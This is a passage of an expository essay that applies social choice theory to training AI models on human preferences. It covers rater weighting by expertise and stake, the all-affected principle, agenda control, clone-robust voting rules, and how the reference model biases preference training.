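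**Information.** Each rater sees a tiny share of the options. A prompt with 1,000 candidate responses has 499,500 pairs, so a rater who judges 50 of them covers about 0.01 percent. Different people also judge different pairs. A developer therefore has to estimate unanimity and majority support, which election officials can count directly. Even if 300 randomly chosen raters all prefer the same answer, up to about 1 percent of the population could still disagree, at the 95 percent confidence level.

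**Generalization.** A reward model constantly has to predict judgments that people haven't given, whereas election officials never have to work out how voters would have ranked a candidate who didn't run. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generalization: from the responses that raters judged to new responses, from the selected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to everyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues add that models will encounter situations no human has faced, such as talking with hundreds of millions of people at once.

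The need to generalize also limits which rankings are possible. The reward model has to score new responses using features they share with responses people have judged. If it scores responses by a weighted sum of their features, and length is the only feature, it can rank the longest response first or the shortest first, but never one in between. Ge and colleagues therefore require pairwise majority consistency only when the reward model can produce the majority's ranking. They give an example in which it can produce each rater's ranking but not the majority's.

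**The final policy.** Users see the trained model's answers, not the reward model's scores. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model can satisfy a criterion that the trained model violates. Suppose every rater prefers A to B, and the reward model satisfies Pareto optimality by scoring A one point higher. If the reference model gave B ten times as often as A, and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. The trained model still gives B nearly four times as often as A.

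A weaker penalty for straying from the reference model would fix this, but it would also magnify small leads. With Bradley–Terry training and $\beta = 10$, a 60 to 40 split between two answers that the reference model gives equally often becomes about 98 to 2. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing "preference collapse". So a designer should state each criterion in terms of the model's actual answers and, because those are partly random, ask how often the model violates it.

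**Random choice.** Few electorates would accept a lottery for president, but a model answers similar questions over and over and can vary what it says. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answer may even be fairer on controversial questions, because any one answer will leave out something that matters to one side. The rule could also choose several answers for the model to list in a single response. When two raters disagree about two options, the model can give each answer half the time, which favors neither rater and neither option. For the 23 raters, the maximal lottery, which no other distribution beats by majority preference on average, gives B about 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent.

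This is a bad way to settle disputes about safety. If a model complies with a dangerous request 5 percent of the time, a user who asks 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of getting an answer, if the attempts are independent. Halpern and colleagues see more promise for it in creative work, where aligned models tend to repeat a small set of high-scoring responses.

Developers can revise a model more often than most countries hold elections, and Klingefjord and colleagues expect people to want updates to an alignment target over time. A poor default does less damage if the developer can replace it within months. But a series of decisions can be unfair even if each one looks fine on its own. For example, if the same 70 percent of raters outvote the same 30 percent on ten questions in a row, the minority has no influence on any of the ten results.

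Bachmann and colleagues propose judging the whole sequence of decisions. In one version, a group that makes up 30 percent of the people with a stake should be able to influence at least 30 percent of the decisions. Their example is a chatbot that recommends degree programs. A single answer may reasonably leave out a particular university, but it is unfair for the chatbot to keep leaving it out when it has suitable programs. To apply such a criterion, a developer must record who lost the earlier decisions and, ideally, how much each one mattered to them.

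## Deciding whose judgments count and how much

A rule satisfies anonymity if the result doesn't depend on who gave which answer, even if every answer carries a name. Most national elections treat voters this way, and there are moral and practical reasons to treat raters the same way.

The moral argument for giving everyone's judgment equal weight is that people have equal standing. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* presents a decision-making method designed to give each person's opinion equal weight, and quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's premise that "all human beings are of intrinsically equal worth". Few would reject that premise, but someone can accept it and still think that people with more to lose should have more say.

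The practical argument for equal weights is that nobody has to rank people. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue against equal power in general, but they accept this argument when it comes to moral competence, the ability to recognize one's own interests and act on other people's. They say that measuring it would be highly controversial and that a low public rank would hurt the people who received it. They would instead set a threshold, such as a minimum age, and treat everyone above it alike. Age is acceptable because nearly everyone eventually passes the threshold, so there is no stigma in waiting.

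Whoever sets the weights can also use them to pick the winner. Among the 23 raters whose majorities formed a cycle, 12 preferred A to B and 11 preferred B to A. If two of those 11 counted double, B would beat A 13 to 12. A developer who uses unequal weights should therefore set and justify them before seeing any judgments.

### What raters are there to do

Whether equal weights make sense depends on why the developer is asking people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

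- Extension: raters answer as the designers would, in cases the designers have no time to judge. If a designer disagrees with a rater, the designer has no reason to hold back from overruling them.
- Evidence: raters' answers tell the designers something they didn't know, either about a fact (whether a dose is right) or about a community's views (whether people find a joke offensive).
- Authority: raters have some right to decide, as a small legislature does, even where the designers think they are wrong.

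Coyne writes mainly about how to select raters and record their disagreements. Those recommendations imply different weights:

| Role | Whose judgments count | Weights the role supports | What a 60 to 40 split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who predict the designers' judgments well | More for raters who agree with the designers | Some raters misread the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | More for accurate raters | Some raters are wrong |
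| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Equal, after correcting the sample | About 60 percent of the community holds the view |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Equal unless there is a moral case for something else | A dispute that needs a fair settlement |

Coyne's clearest example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they marked down rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Filtering for agreement is reasonable if raters stand in for designers, but it would defeat the purpose of a project that claimed to let the public decide, because it would keep people who disagreed with the company from voting. In work published the same year, Anthropic let its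 raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them for agreement. Coyne classifies this work as evidence.

Coyne warns that a developer may advertise public authority while keeping control, which makes the raters seem responsible for harm that is still mostly the developer's responsibility. Evidence and authority can support each other, as when people comply with a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court selected the jurors. But extension and authority can't support each other, because authority requires raters to be independent of the designers.

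Because a single chatbot raises different kinds of questions, Coyne recommends collecting and combining judgments separately for each kind. Judgments about whether a medication dose is correct should serve as evidence. Tone can follow the designers' taste, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Judgments about whether the model should take a stance on a political controversy should carry authority. Someone still has to decide how much each of these judgments counts in the final model, and Coyne acknowledges that the same three roles apply to that decision.

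Authority is the hardest role to give raters in practice, because the developer hires them, writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne argues that organizations can still delegate power to bodies that then act on their own, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But laws usually protect such agencies from the governments that created them. Raters have authority only as far as the developer has agreed to be bound by their answers, and Coyne notes that developers seldom agree to this explicitly.

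### Weighting by expertise

Where a question has a correct answer, there is an exact theory of how much an expert's vote should count. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each is equally likely to be the correct one before anyone votes, and that a rater with accuracy $p$ picks it with probability $p$. Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the rule most likely to be right gives each rater the weight

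$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A vote for A from a rater with accuracy 0.9 is nine times as likely if A is correct as if B is, so it multiplies the odds in A's favor by 9. A vote from a rater with accuracy 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. If the raters err independently, we can multiply these factors, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights.

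Consider three raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right in three kinds of case:

- All three are right: $0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.324$.
- The expert and exactly one other are right: $0.9 \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.432$.
- Only the expert is wrong: $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$.

With equal weights, the group is right 79.2 percent of the time. The optimal weights are about 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each of the others, who can't outvote the expert even together. The optimally weighted rule therefore always follows the expert and is right 90 percent of the time.

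A large enough group of less accurate raters can make up for a lack of expertise. Six raters with accuracy 0.6 outweigh the expert if they all agree, and a simple majority vote among about 40 of them is right roughly 90 percent of the time. But this depends heavily on the raters making their errors independently. Suppose ten raters with accuracy 0.6 all look up the answer on the same unreliable website, so they are always right or wrong together. Their weights add up to about 4.1, so they outvote the expert every time, and the supposedly optimal rule is right only 60 percent of the time. Raters who follow the same written guidelines or consult the same chatbot may also make the same mistakes.

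The designer also has to estimate each rater's accuracy. A rater who gets ten out of ten test questions right has a measured accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so the designer needs to pull estimates from short tests toward the average. A rater with accuracy 0.5 is guessing and gets a weight of zero. Below 0.5, the weight is negative, and the rule counts the rater's vote for the opposite answer. Reversing the vote makes sense if the rater has misread the labels on the buttons, but it is much less attractive if the rater disagrees with everyone else.

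### Learning whom to trust without an answer key

Most preference data has no known correct answers, so recent methods estimate each rater's reliability from the raters' answers. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Their method estimates these preferences from the votes, scores each rater by how well their votes match the estimates, and uses the scores to improve the estimates, repeating until the estimates stop changing. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training.

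They tested this on two public datasets with several judgments per comparison, adding it to three training methods and two models. They measured the results on standard benchmarks where a language model compares answers with those of older versions of GPT-4. The method improved 32 of 36 scores, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. In a typical case, one model's win rate on hard questions rose from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. When they removed the reliability estimates but kept the extra weight for agreement, the rate fell to 42.5 percent, so the gain in that case came from estimating the raters' reliability.

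This is decent evidence that the method removes careless answers. But benchmarks of general helpfulness can't show whether it treats real disagreement fairly, and there are two reasons for concern. First, the method discards comparisons it classifies as ties, and their share rose from about 12 percent under simple voting to 29 percent in one dataset and 32 percent in the other. If raters split on those comparisons because their values differ, the method threw out the questions on which the choice of rule matters most. Second, in the dataset that identified its raters, the lowest reliability scores went mainly to people who had answered very few questions. So the method can rate someone as unreliable just because it has little data about them.

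Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow negative weights. They fit one reward function $R$ for everyone and a trust value $\alpha$ for each rater, whose chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(R(x) - R(y))}}$$

This is Bradley–Terry training with an extra multiplier, $\alpha$, for each rater. If $\alpha$ is near zero, the method ignores the rater's answers, and if it is negative, the method reverses them. The researchers tested the method with simulated raters, some of whom followed a true goal, some answered at random and some consistently opposed the goal. On simulated robot tasks with three raters who followed the goal and one who opposed it, reversing the opposing rater's answers produced better behavior than treating all raters alike.

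The method can't determine which side is right, however, because flipping the sign of $R$ and of every trust value leaves its predicted answers unchanged. Training starts with equal trust in every rater, so the number of raters on each side determines which version the method learns. In 200 simulations with three faithful raters and one opponent, the method always recovered the true goal, but it never did with one faithful rater and three opponents.

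A rater's accuracy $p$ has no meaning when there is no correct answer, as when three raters prefer frank answers and a fourth consistently prefers gentle ones. A program can still calculate how often each rater agrees with the others, and by that measure the fourth will look unreliable. At best, the fourth rater's vote then counts for less. With negative weights, each of their votes for a gentle answer counts as a vote for a frank one. A minority would do better under such a rule by not voting, which is the failure the participation criterion is meant to prevent.

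Even genuine experts have a weak claim to extra votes on questions of value. The philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes each, partly because he thought they would judge more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call the scheme unacceptable because technical knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to speak for other people's interests. They allow an exception when everyone has the same interests and differs only in information, as in the calculation above. Otherwise, they say, experts should have influence by persuading others before the vote. Raters in ordinary preference training work alone, so a developer who follows this advice has to give experts a chance to persuade them, for example by showing raters a doctor's explanation before they compare two medical answers.

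### Weighting by stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects how well their life goes, so feeling strongly about the question isn't enough to give them a stake.

The admissions chatbot learned to mention the Pell Grant less because most of its users were well off. Suppose 90 users would each lose 1 point of well-being by reading about the grant, and 10 poorer students would each gain 20. A simple majority vote would drop the information by 90 to 10, but a vote weighted by stakes would keep it by 200 to 90.

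Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that giving people power in proportion to their stakes expresses equal respect better than equal votes do, because equal votes let people with little at stake control those with a lot. They also appeal to autonomy, since proportionality gives a person all the power over a choice that affects only them. For a chatbot, this supports letting users set whatever affects nobody else, such as the tone of their own conversations.

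Their third argument is a theorem. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well option $x$ serves person $i$'s interests. For a vote between $x$ and $y$, give each person the weight $|I_i(x) - I_i(y)|$. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the weighted majority always favors the option with the larger total of $I_i$ across everyone. This is because the weight on $x$'s side minus the weight on $y$'s side is the sum of $I_i(x) - I_i(y)$ over everyone, which is the difference between the totals. A designer who wants to give priority to people who are worse off can first apply to each $I_i$ a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, and the proof still works.

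Because the totals are ordinary numbers, the weighted majorities can't form a cycle. These three raters have the rankings from Condorcet's cycle, ABC, BCA and CAB:

| Rater | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 6 |

With equal votes, the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each vote is weighted by the rater's stake in that choice, A still beats B, by 8 to 4, and B still beats C, by 5 to 3. But A now beats C by 10 to 4, because rater 1 has a great deal at stake in that choice and raters 2 and 3 have little.

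Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer the objection that anyone who could measure interests this precisely would not need a vote. They argue that it is often possible to know how much is at stake for a person without knowing which option that person would prefer. People with epilepsy clearly have a large stake in what a chatbot says about seizures, but they may disagree about how many warnings it should include. This is a fair reply when differences in stakes are large and obvious, but the theorem needs a separate weight for every person on every pair of options, and a chatbot has far too many pairs for that. Brighouse and Fleurbaey present the principle as a guideline, and they care more that people with higher stakes have more power than that the proportions are exact.

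The objection about who measures the stakes is harder to answer. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that measuring them requires a theory of justice to settle what counts as an interest and whose interests have priority. People disagree about justice at least as much as they disagree about chatbots. If raters report their own stakes, they have a reason to exaggerate. Assigning a stake to each group is cruder but easier to check, and a developer can publish the reasons. If the developer estimates stakes privately, it can decide the outcome while appearing to hold a vote.

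Proportional weights don't always give proportional influence. If one person has one vote and three others have two each, the person with one vote can never change the result, since any two of the others have a majority of the seven votes. This problem matters for small panels but mostly disappears in large groups.

### Who is affected, and how far that reaches

The designer also has to decide who gets a say at all, since excluding people gives their judgments a weight of zero. The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). A developer that listens only to its users fails this test, because a chatbot also affects people it describes falsely, patients whose doctors consult it, and the classmates of students who use it to cheat.

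In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political theorist Robert Goodin argues that whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who takes part. So nobody can apply the all-affected principle by first identifying the affected people and then letting them decide. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in practice means including almost everyone on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but concludes that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of a democracy.

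The all-affected principle's global reach is less of a problem when people's weights can differ, because people whom a decision barely affects can take part without having much influence on it. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby defend a version in which a person's weight depends only on how much the decision affects them, regardless of their weight in other decisions. They reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes, so even people who agree that affected interests should count disagree about the formula.

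The principle also excludes people with no stake in a decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that such people should have no formal power over it. Many paid raters judge answers to questions that will never affect them, such as questions about another country's tax forms. A stake-based rule would give these raters no vote on what the answers should be like, though they could still provide evidence about whether an answer is correct or clearly written.

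Future people and animals can't vote, however much they have at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving their share of power to trustees, chosen as those most likely to take proper account of their interests. They would have the whole electorate represent the political interests of children and future generations, without giving parents extra votes. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that small children and animals may need dedicated representatives in AI alignment. But the choice of trustee can determine the outcome. A farmer and an animal rights campaigner may both sincerely claim to represent a chicken's interests, but they would want a chatbot to say very different things about factory farming.

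The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that the distant future poses no problem for the principle, because people alive today can't affect anyone who lives several generations later. The usual reasoning behind such claims is that today's choices change who will be born, so nobody in the distant future is better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. This keeps the principle manageable, but it also implies that a decision that left the world in ruins 200 years from now would affect none of the people living then. Few people worried about the long-term effects of AI will find that reassuring.

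*Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* notes that the three most common objections to the principle are all that it is unworkable. The paper defends the principle as an account of who ought to be included, separate from any plan for organizing a vote. A developer can use it this way by listing the groups a system affects and explaining why some of them have no representative.

### Letting participants set the weights

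Designers can avoid imposing weights by asking participants what the weights should be. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing the recipients by hand, and 20 percent of the organizations received 70 percent of the donations.

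The researchers helped staff, recipient organizations, volunteers and donors build an algorithm to recommend recipients for donations. Each participant trained or wrote a small model of their own priorities, such as keeping drives short or serving poor neighborhoods. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. A staff member still made the final choice.

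All but one of the participants wanted people's weight to depend on their role. Lee and colleagues averaged their answers:

| Group | Average share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46 percent |
| Recipient organizations | 24 percent |
| Volunteers | 19 percent |
| Donors | 11 percent |

Their reasons involved both expertise and stake. They gave staff the most weight because staff run the operation and know the whole system, and donors the least because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves their doors. The donors agreed, which is a little surprising, since Goodin notes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that people who already have votes tend to resist extending them to others, which would dilute their own. But a grocery store manager probably loses very little by giving up influence over where leftover bread goes, and people may be less willing to give up influence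 over how a chatbot discusses their religion.

To apply the weights, the researchers gave each group its share of 100 votes and divided it evenly among the members. The three employees had about 15 votes each. With eight participants from recipient organizations, an even split of 24 votes would give them 3 each. An individual's weight therefore depends on the size of the group as well as the group's weight. A group's weight also doesn't guarantee it a matching share of the outcomes, which requires a different kind of rule.

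In tests on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without making the deliveries less efficient. The tests don't show how much of the gain in equity came from the weights. The larger weakness is that the people who eat the food didn't take part, and all but one of the participants were white. The researchers explained that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the people who eat the food, for privacy reasons, and that these people generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. The researchers attributed the lack of racial diversity to relying on volunteers from a mostly white group.

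The study also shows that equal treatment is hard to avoid completely, since the unequal weights came from an average that counted each participant's answer equally. Choosing weights requires a starting rule, and if that rule also used unequal weights, those would need their own justification. Bachmann and colleagues recommend deciding group weights democratically, for instance through a council that deliberates with expert advice, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override what people said. That seems right for decisions that affect the public, as long as the council includes the people likely to end up with low weights.

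### Equal votes, unequal influence

A rule can satisfy anonymity perfectly while some people have many times the influence of others, because the axiom covers only the answers that reach the rule. (It also treats each account as a person, so it needs identity checks to mean anything.)

Recruitment has the largest effect, since people the developer never asks have no influence. Conitzer and colleagues treat raters as stand-ins for everyone an AI system will affect. They note that developers have mostly found raters through online labor platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They suggest borrowing methods from citizens' assemblies, which select ordinary people at random while keeping the group representative. People could also elect their representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. If 50 people choose to delegate to the same person, that person's judgment has 51 times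 the usual weight.

Screening can undo careful recruitment by excluding people whom AI systems will affect. For example, the public constitution team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, who therefore had no say in the result.

Preference training normally counts every comparison equally, so each person's influence is proportional to the number of comparisons they make. If one rater makes 600 comparisons and nine others make 50 each, the first rater supplies 57 percent of the data and can outweigh the other nine combined. In OpenAI's study of its Model Spec, some participants could judge four times as many prompts as others, which would give them four times the influence if every ranking counted equally.

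A developer can restore equality among raters by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made. The data then become less informative, because the result depends more on people who made few comparisons. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,050 comparisons in this example become about as informative as 550 equally weighted ones. A cap on comparisons per person avoids part of this loss if the developer sets it before collecting the data.

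Reweighting raters to match a population deliberately changes how much influence each rater has. If people over 65 are 20 percent of the population but only 5 percent of the raters, each of them gets a weight of 4, and everyone else gets about 0.84. This formally violates anonymity, since swapping an older rater's answers with a younger rater's can now change the result. Reweighting still aims for equality, but among the people the raters represent, so it applies anonymity to the population rather than the sample. That is the natural choice if raters serve as evidence about a community or hold authority on its behalf.

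Weighting can't create information that the sample lacks. If 50 of 1,000 raters were over 65, an estimate of that group's views would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Weighting also doesn't help if older people who join online panels think differently from those who don't. Coyne distinguishes a representative sample, which matches the population's proportions, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of experiences. To find out what harms a model might cause, a developer should recruit many more people from small groups than their share of the population. It can then weight their answers back down to estimate what the population thinks.

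Someone also has to choose which population the raters should match. A company may prefer its current users because they are easy to describe, but that choice gives no weight to people who stopped using the system because of how it behaved.

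## Deciding who writes the options and treating options evenly

Neutrality means treating all options alike, just as anonymity means treating all raters alike. Plurality, the Borda count, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Copeland all satisfy neutrality when there are no ties to break, but may not when there are.

But neutrality applies only to the options on the list. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its center, and the developer samples four replies that all favor the ban. A neutral rule treats the four replies evenly, but the model still learns to favor the ban. Raters who oppose it can only pick the reply they dislike least. Whoever writes the list, or trains the model that writes it, has power over the result that a neutral rule can't remove.

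### How much power the list gives

Majorities of the 23 raters formed a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose a developer holds a majority vote between two of the replies and then pits the winner against the third. If A faces B first, C wins the final vote. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins. A developer who knows the rankings can therefore make any of the three replies win by choosing the order of the votes.

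The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this power is almost unlimited when options differ in more than one way. He treated options as points in a space with at least two dimensions, where each voter prefers the option closer to their ideal point. Such a space rarely has a Condorcet winner, and without one, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

Three raters are enough to show how. Suppose replies vary on two scales, such as caution and formality, and the raters' ideal replies lie at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 9). Each new reply in the table faces the one above it:

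| Reply | Distance from rater 1's ideal | Distance from rater 2's ideal | Distance from rater 3's ideal | Who prefers it to the reply above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | |
| (5, −2) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | Raters 1 and 2 |
| (−4, 3) | 5.0 | 14.3 | 10.8 | Raters 1 and 3 |
| (14, 13) | 19.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 | Raters 2 and 3 |

Every new reply wins by two votes to one, yet all three raters like the last reply less than the one they started with.

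Someone can do this on purpose only if they know what everyone wants and the voters judge each pair on its merits. Legislators who saw where the votes were heading could reject the first change, but raters who compare two replies usually don't know what comes next. A company that repeatedly tests a new version of its model against the current one, and keeps whichever more users prefer, is also holding a series of majority votes. It would probably take bad intentions or a lot of bad luck to drift this far.

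A rule that considers all the options at once doesn't depend on the order of votes, but its result still depends on which options are listed. Under instant runoff, A wins among the 23 raters. If the person who wrote B withdraws it, C beats A by 15 to 8. Anyone who ranks the replies B, C, A, as nine of the raters do, would prefer that result, so B's author may do better by withdrawing B.

Economists call this strategic candidacy. Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton proved in 2001 that, with three or more potential candidates, a losing candidate can sometimes change the winner by entering or leaving the race under any non-dictatorial voting rule that elects unanimous favorites. The people who propose principles for an AI constitution and the developers who decide which chatbot responses raters see have their own goals, which could influence the options they include.

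### How near-duplicates change the result

Language models make it very easy to distort a list by accident, because they tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Suppose 52 raters prefer X to Y and 48 prefer Y to X. The developer then adds Y', which everyone finds slightly worse than Y:

| Number of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | X | Y | Y' |
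| 48 | Y | Y' | X |

Before the addition, X led the Borda count by 52 points to 48. Now X has 104 points, Y has 148 and Y' has 48, so Y wins even though nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. Y gained 100 points from beating its own inferior copy, while X gained only 52. Because idealized Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score, its ranking would switch in the same way.

Plurality still picks X here because nobody puts Y' first, but duplicates cause the opposite problem under plurality by splitting an option's support. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, with 26 percent choosing each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent.

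Under the Borda count, adding a copy of an option can also hurt the original. C led B by 25 points to 24 among the 23 raters. If we add an identical copy of C and the raters split evenly over which version to rank higher, each version averages 36.5 points, but B gets 37 and wins. B does better against C than against A, and its contest with C now counts twice.

Clones are options that every rater ranks together, with no other option between them. The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding or removing clones should make no difference, a property called independence of clones. If a rule has this property, removing all but one of a set of clones never makes a winning option outside the set lose. If one of the clones was winning, the remaining clone wins.

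Instant runoff, a refined version of ranked pairs, and Schulze's method all satisfy this axiom. Schulze's method compares chains of majority victories, such as A over B and B over C. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. The winner is the option whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back.

### Clones that are not quite identical

Exact clones are rare when many people vote. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, although parties often ran several candidates. A more useful axiom would also cover options that *almost* every rater ranks side by side, but Delemazure proves that no reasonable rule can fully satisfy such an axiom. The proof needs only three options, and a version with 101 raters looks like this:

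| Number of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | B | C |
| 50 | C | B | A |
| 1 | A | C | B |

B and C are exact clones here, and only one rater ranks C between A and B. If A wins, B should win once A is removed, but C beats B by 51 to 50. If B wins, C should win once B is removed, but A beats C by 51 to 50. If C wins, B should win once C is removed, but A beats B by the same margin. So every rule that follows the majority when only two options remain violates the axiom. Adding raters to the two large groups makes A and B as close to exact clones as one likes.

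Delemazure then tries a weaker axiom, which requires only that the designer can safely remove one of the two near-clones. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's method all violate even this axiom when there are four or more options. It is still unknown whether any sensible rule satisfies it.

These rules do better in practice than the proofs suggest. Delemazure tested the full version of the axiom on 2,581 votes in which five people each ranked four statements that an AI system had written for them. Exact clones appeared in 36.5 percent of the votes, about twice as often as in random rankings. The table gives the share of pairs for which each rule satisfied the axiom:

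| Rule | Exact clones | Pairs that one rater in five separates | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100 percent | 85 percent | 62 percent |
| Ranked pairs | 100 percent | 83 percent | 62 percent |
| Plurality | 91 percent | 73 percent | 48 percent |
| Borda count | 91 percent | 71 percent | 54 percent |

A designer who expects many similar options therefore has a good reason to prefer instant runoff or ranked pairs, even though a near-clone still changes their result about one time in six.

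### Reweighting the training data

Most developers train reward models instead of holding elections, so they need a version of the axiom that applies to scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) defines one using a distance that measures how similar two responses are. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta$, there is some distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one gives the two responses scores within $\delta$ of each other and changes no existing score by more than $\delta$.

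Ordinary Bradley–Terry training fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each response a weight $w$, the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. Suppose the possible responses fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contains three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the weight of (1, 1) drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone, and a closer copy would bring the total nearer to 0.375.

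Training then minimizes the usual loss with each comparison weighted by both responses, plus a small penalty on large scores:

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

The fitted scores rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which beating a response counts for more if few other responses resemble it. For the 23 raters, giving each version of C half the usual weight puts C back in first place.

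To illustrate the effect, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With ordinary training, adding near-duplicate descriptions moved the top score from romance to art. With the weighted loss, adding them barely changed the scores. The researchers note that this doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in real training data.

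The repair depends on how the developer measures similarity. Procaccia and colleagues measured the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may well be close by that measure, though the larger dose could kill the patient. Halpern and colleagues note that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close. That requires judging which differences matter, and raters may disagree about that too.

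The proof also assumes that raters choose almost at random between near-identical responses. The example with 52 and 48 raters breaks this assumption because all of them prefer Y to Y', so X still loses after the repair. With Y and Y' each given half as much weight as X, Y has a weighted win rate of 61.5 percent and X has 51 percent. X stays ahead only if fewer than 58 percent of raters prefer Y to Y'. Under ordinary training, that threshold is 56 percent. The repair therefore works against rewordings that people barely notice, but does little about a decoy that is similar to Y and consistently a bit worse.

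The theory also needs many comparisons of every pair, but in practice developers often generate new responses for each comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option. Switching to a maximal lottery isn't a complete solution either. Halpern and colleagues report that exact clones don't affect it, but approximate clones can, however close they are.

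### The reference model's head start

Even a perfectly neutral reward model can produce a trained model that favors some answers, because of the penalty for straying from the reference model. Let $p(y)$ be the reference model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $q(y)$ the trained model's. The final step of preference training looks for the $q$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

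The first sum is the average reward, and the second measures how far the model has strayed. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This means that $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$ must be the same for every answer, which rearranges into the familiar formula

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for both and cancels out of the odds. If the reference model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the trained model will too, even though the raters were evenly divided. This violates neutrality. If 60 percent of raters prefer the more common answer and then everyone switches sides, the rewards trade places but the final probabilities don't, because the reference model still gives the same answer more often.

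The head start works like a supermajority requirement. With two answers and Bradley–Terry training, it is easy to calculate how many raters must prefer the rarer answer before the trained model gives both equally often:

| Value of $\beta$ | Share of raters needed to overcome a 90 to 10 head start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 percent |
| 1 | 90 percent |
| 2 | 75 percent |
| 10 | 55 percent |

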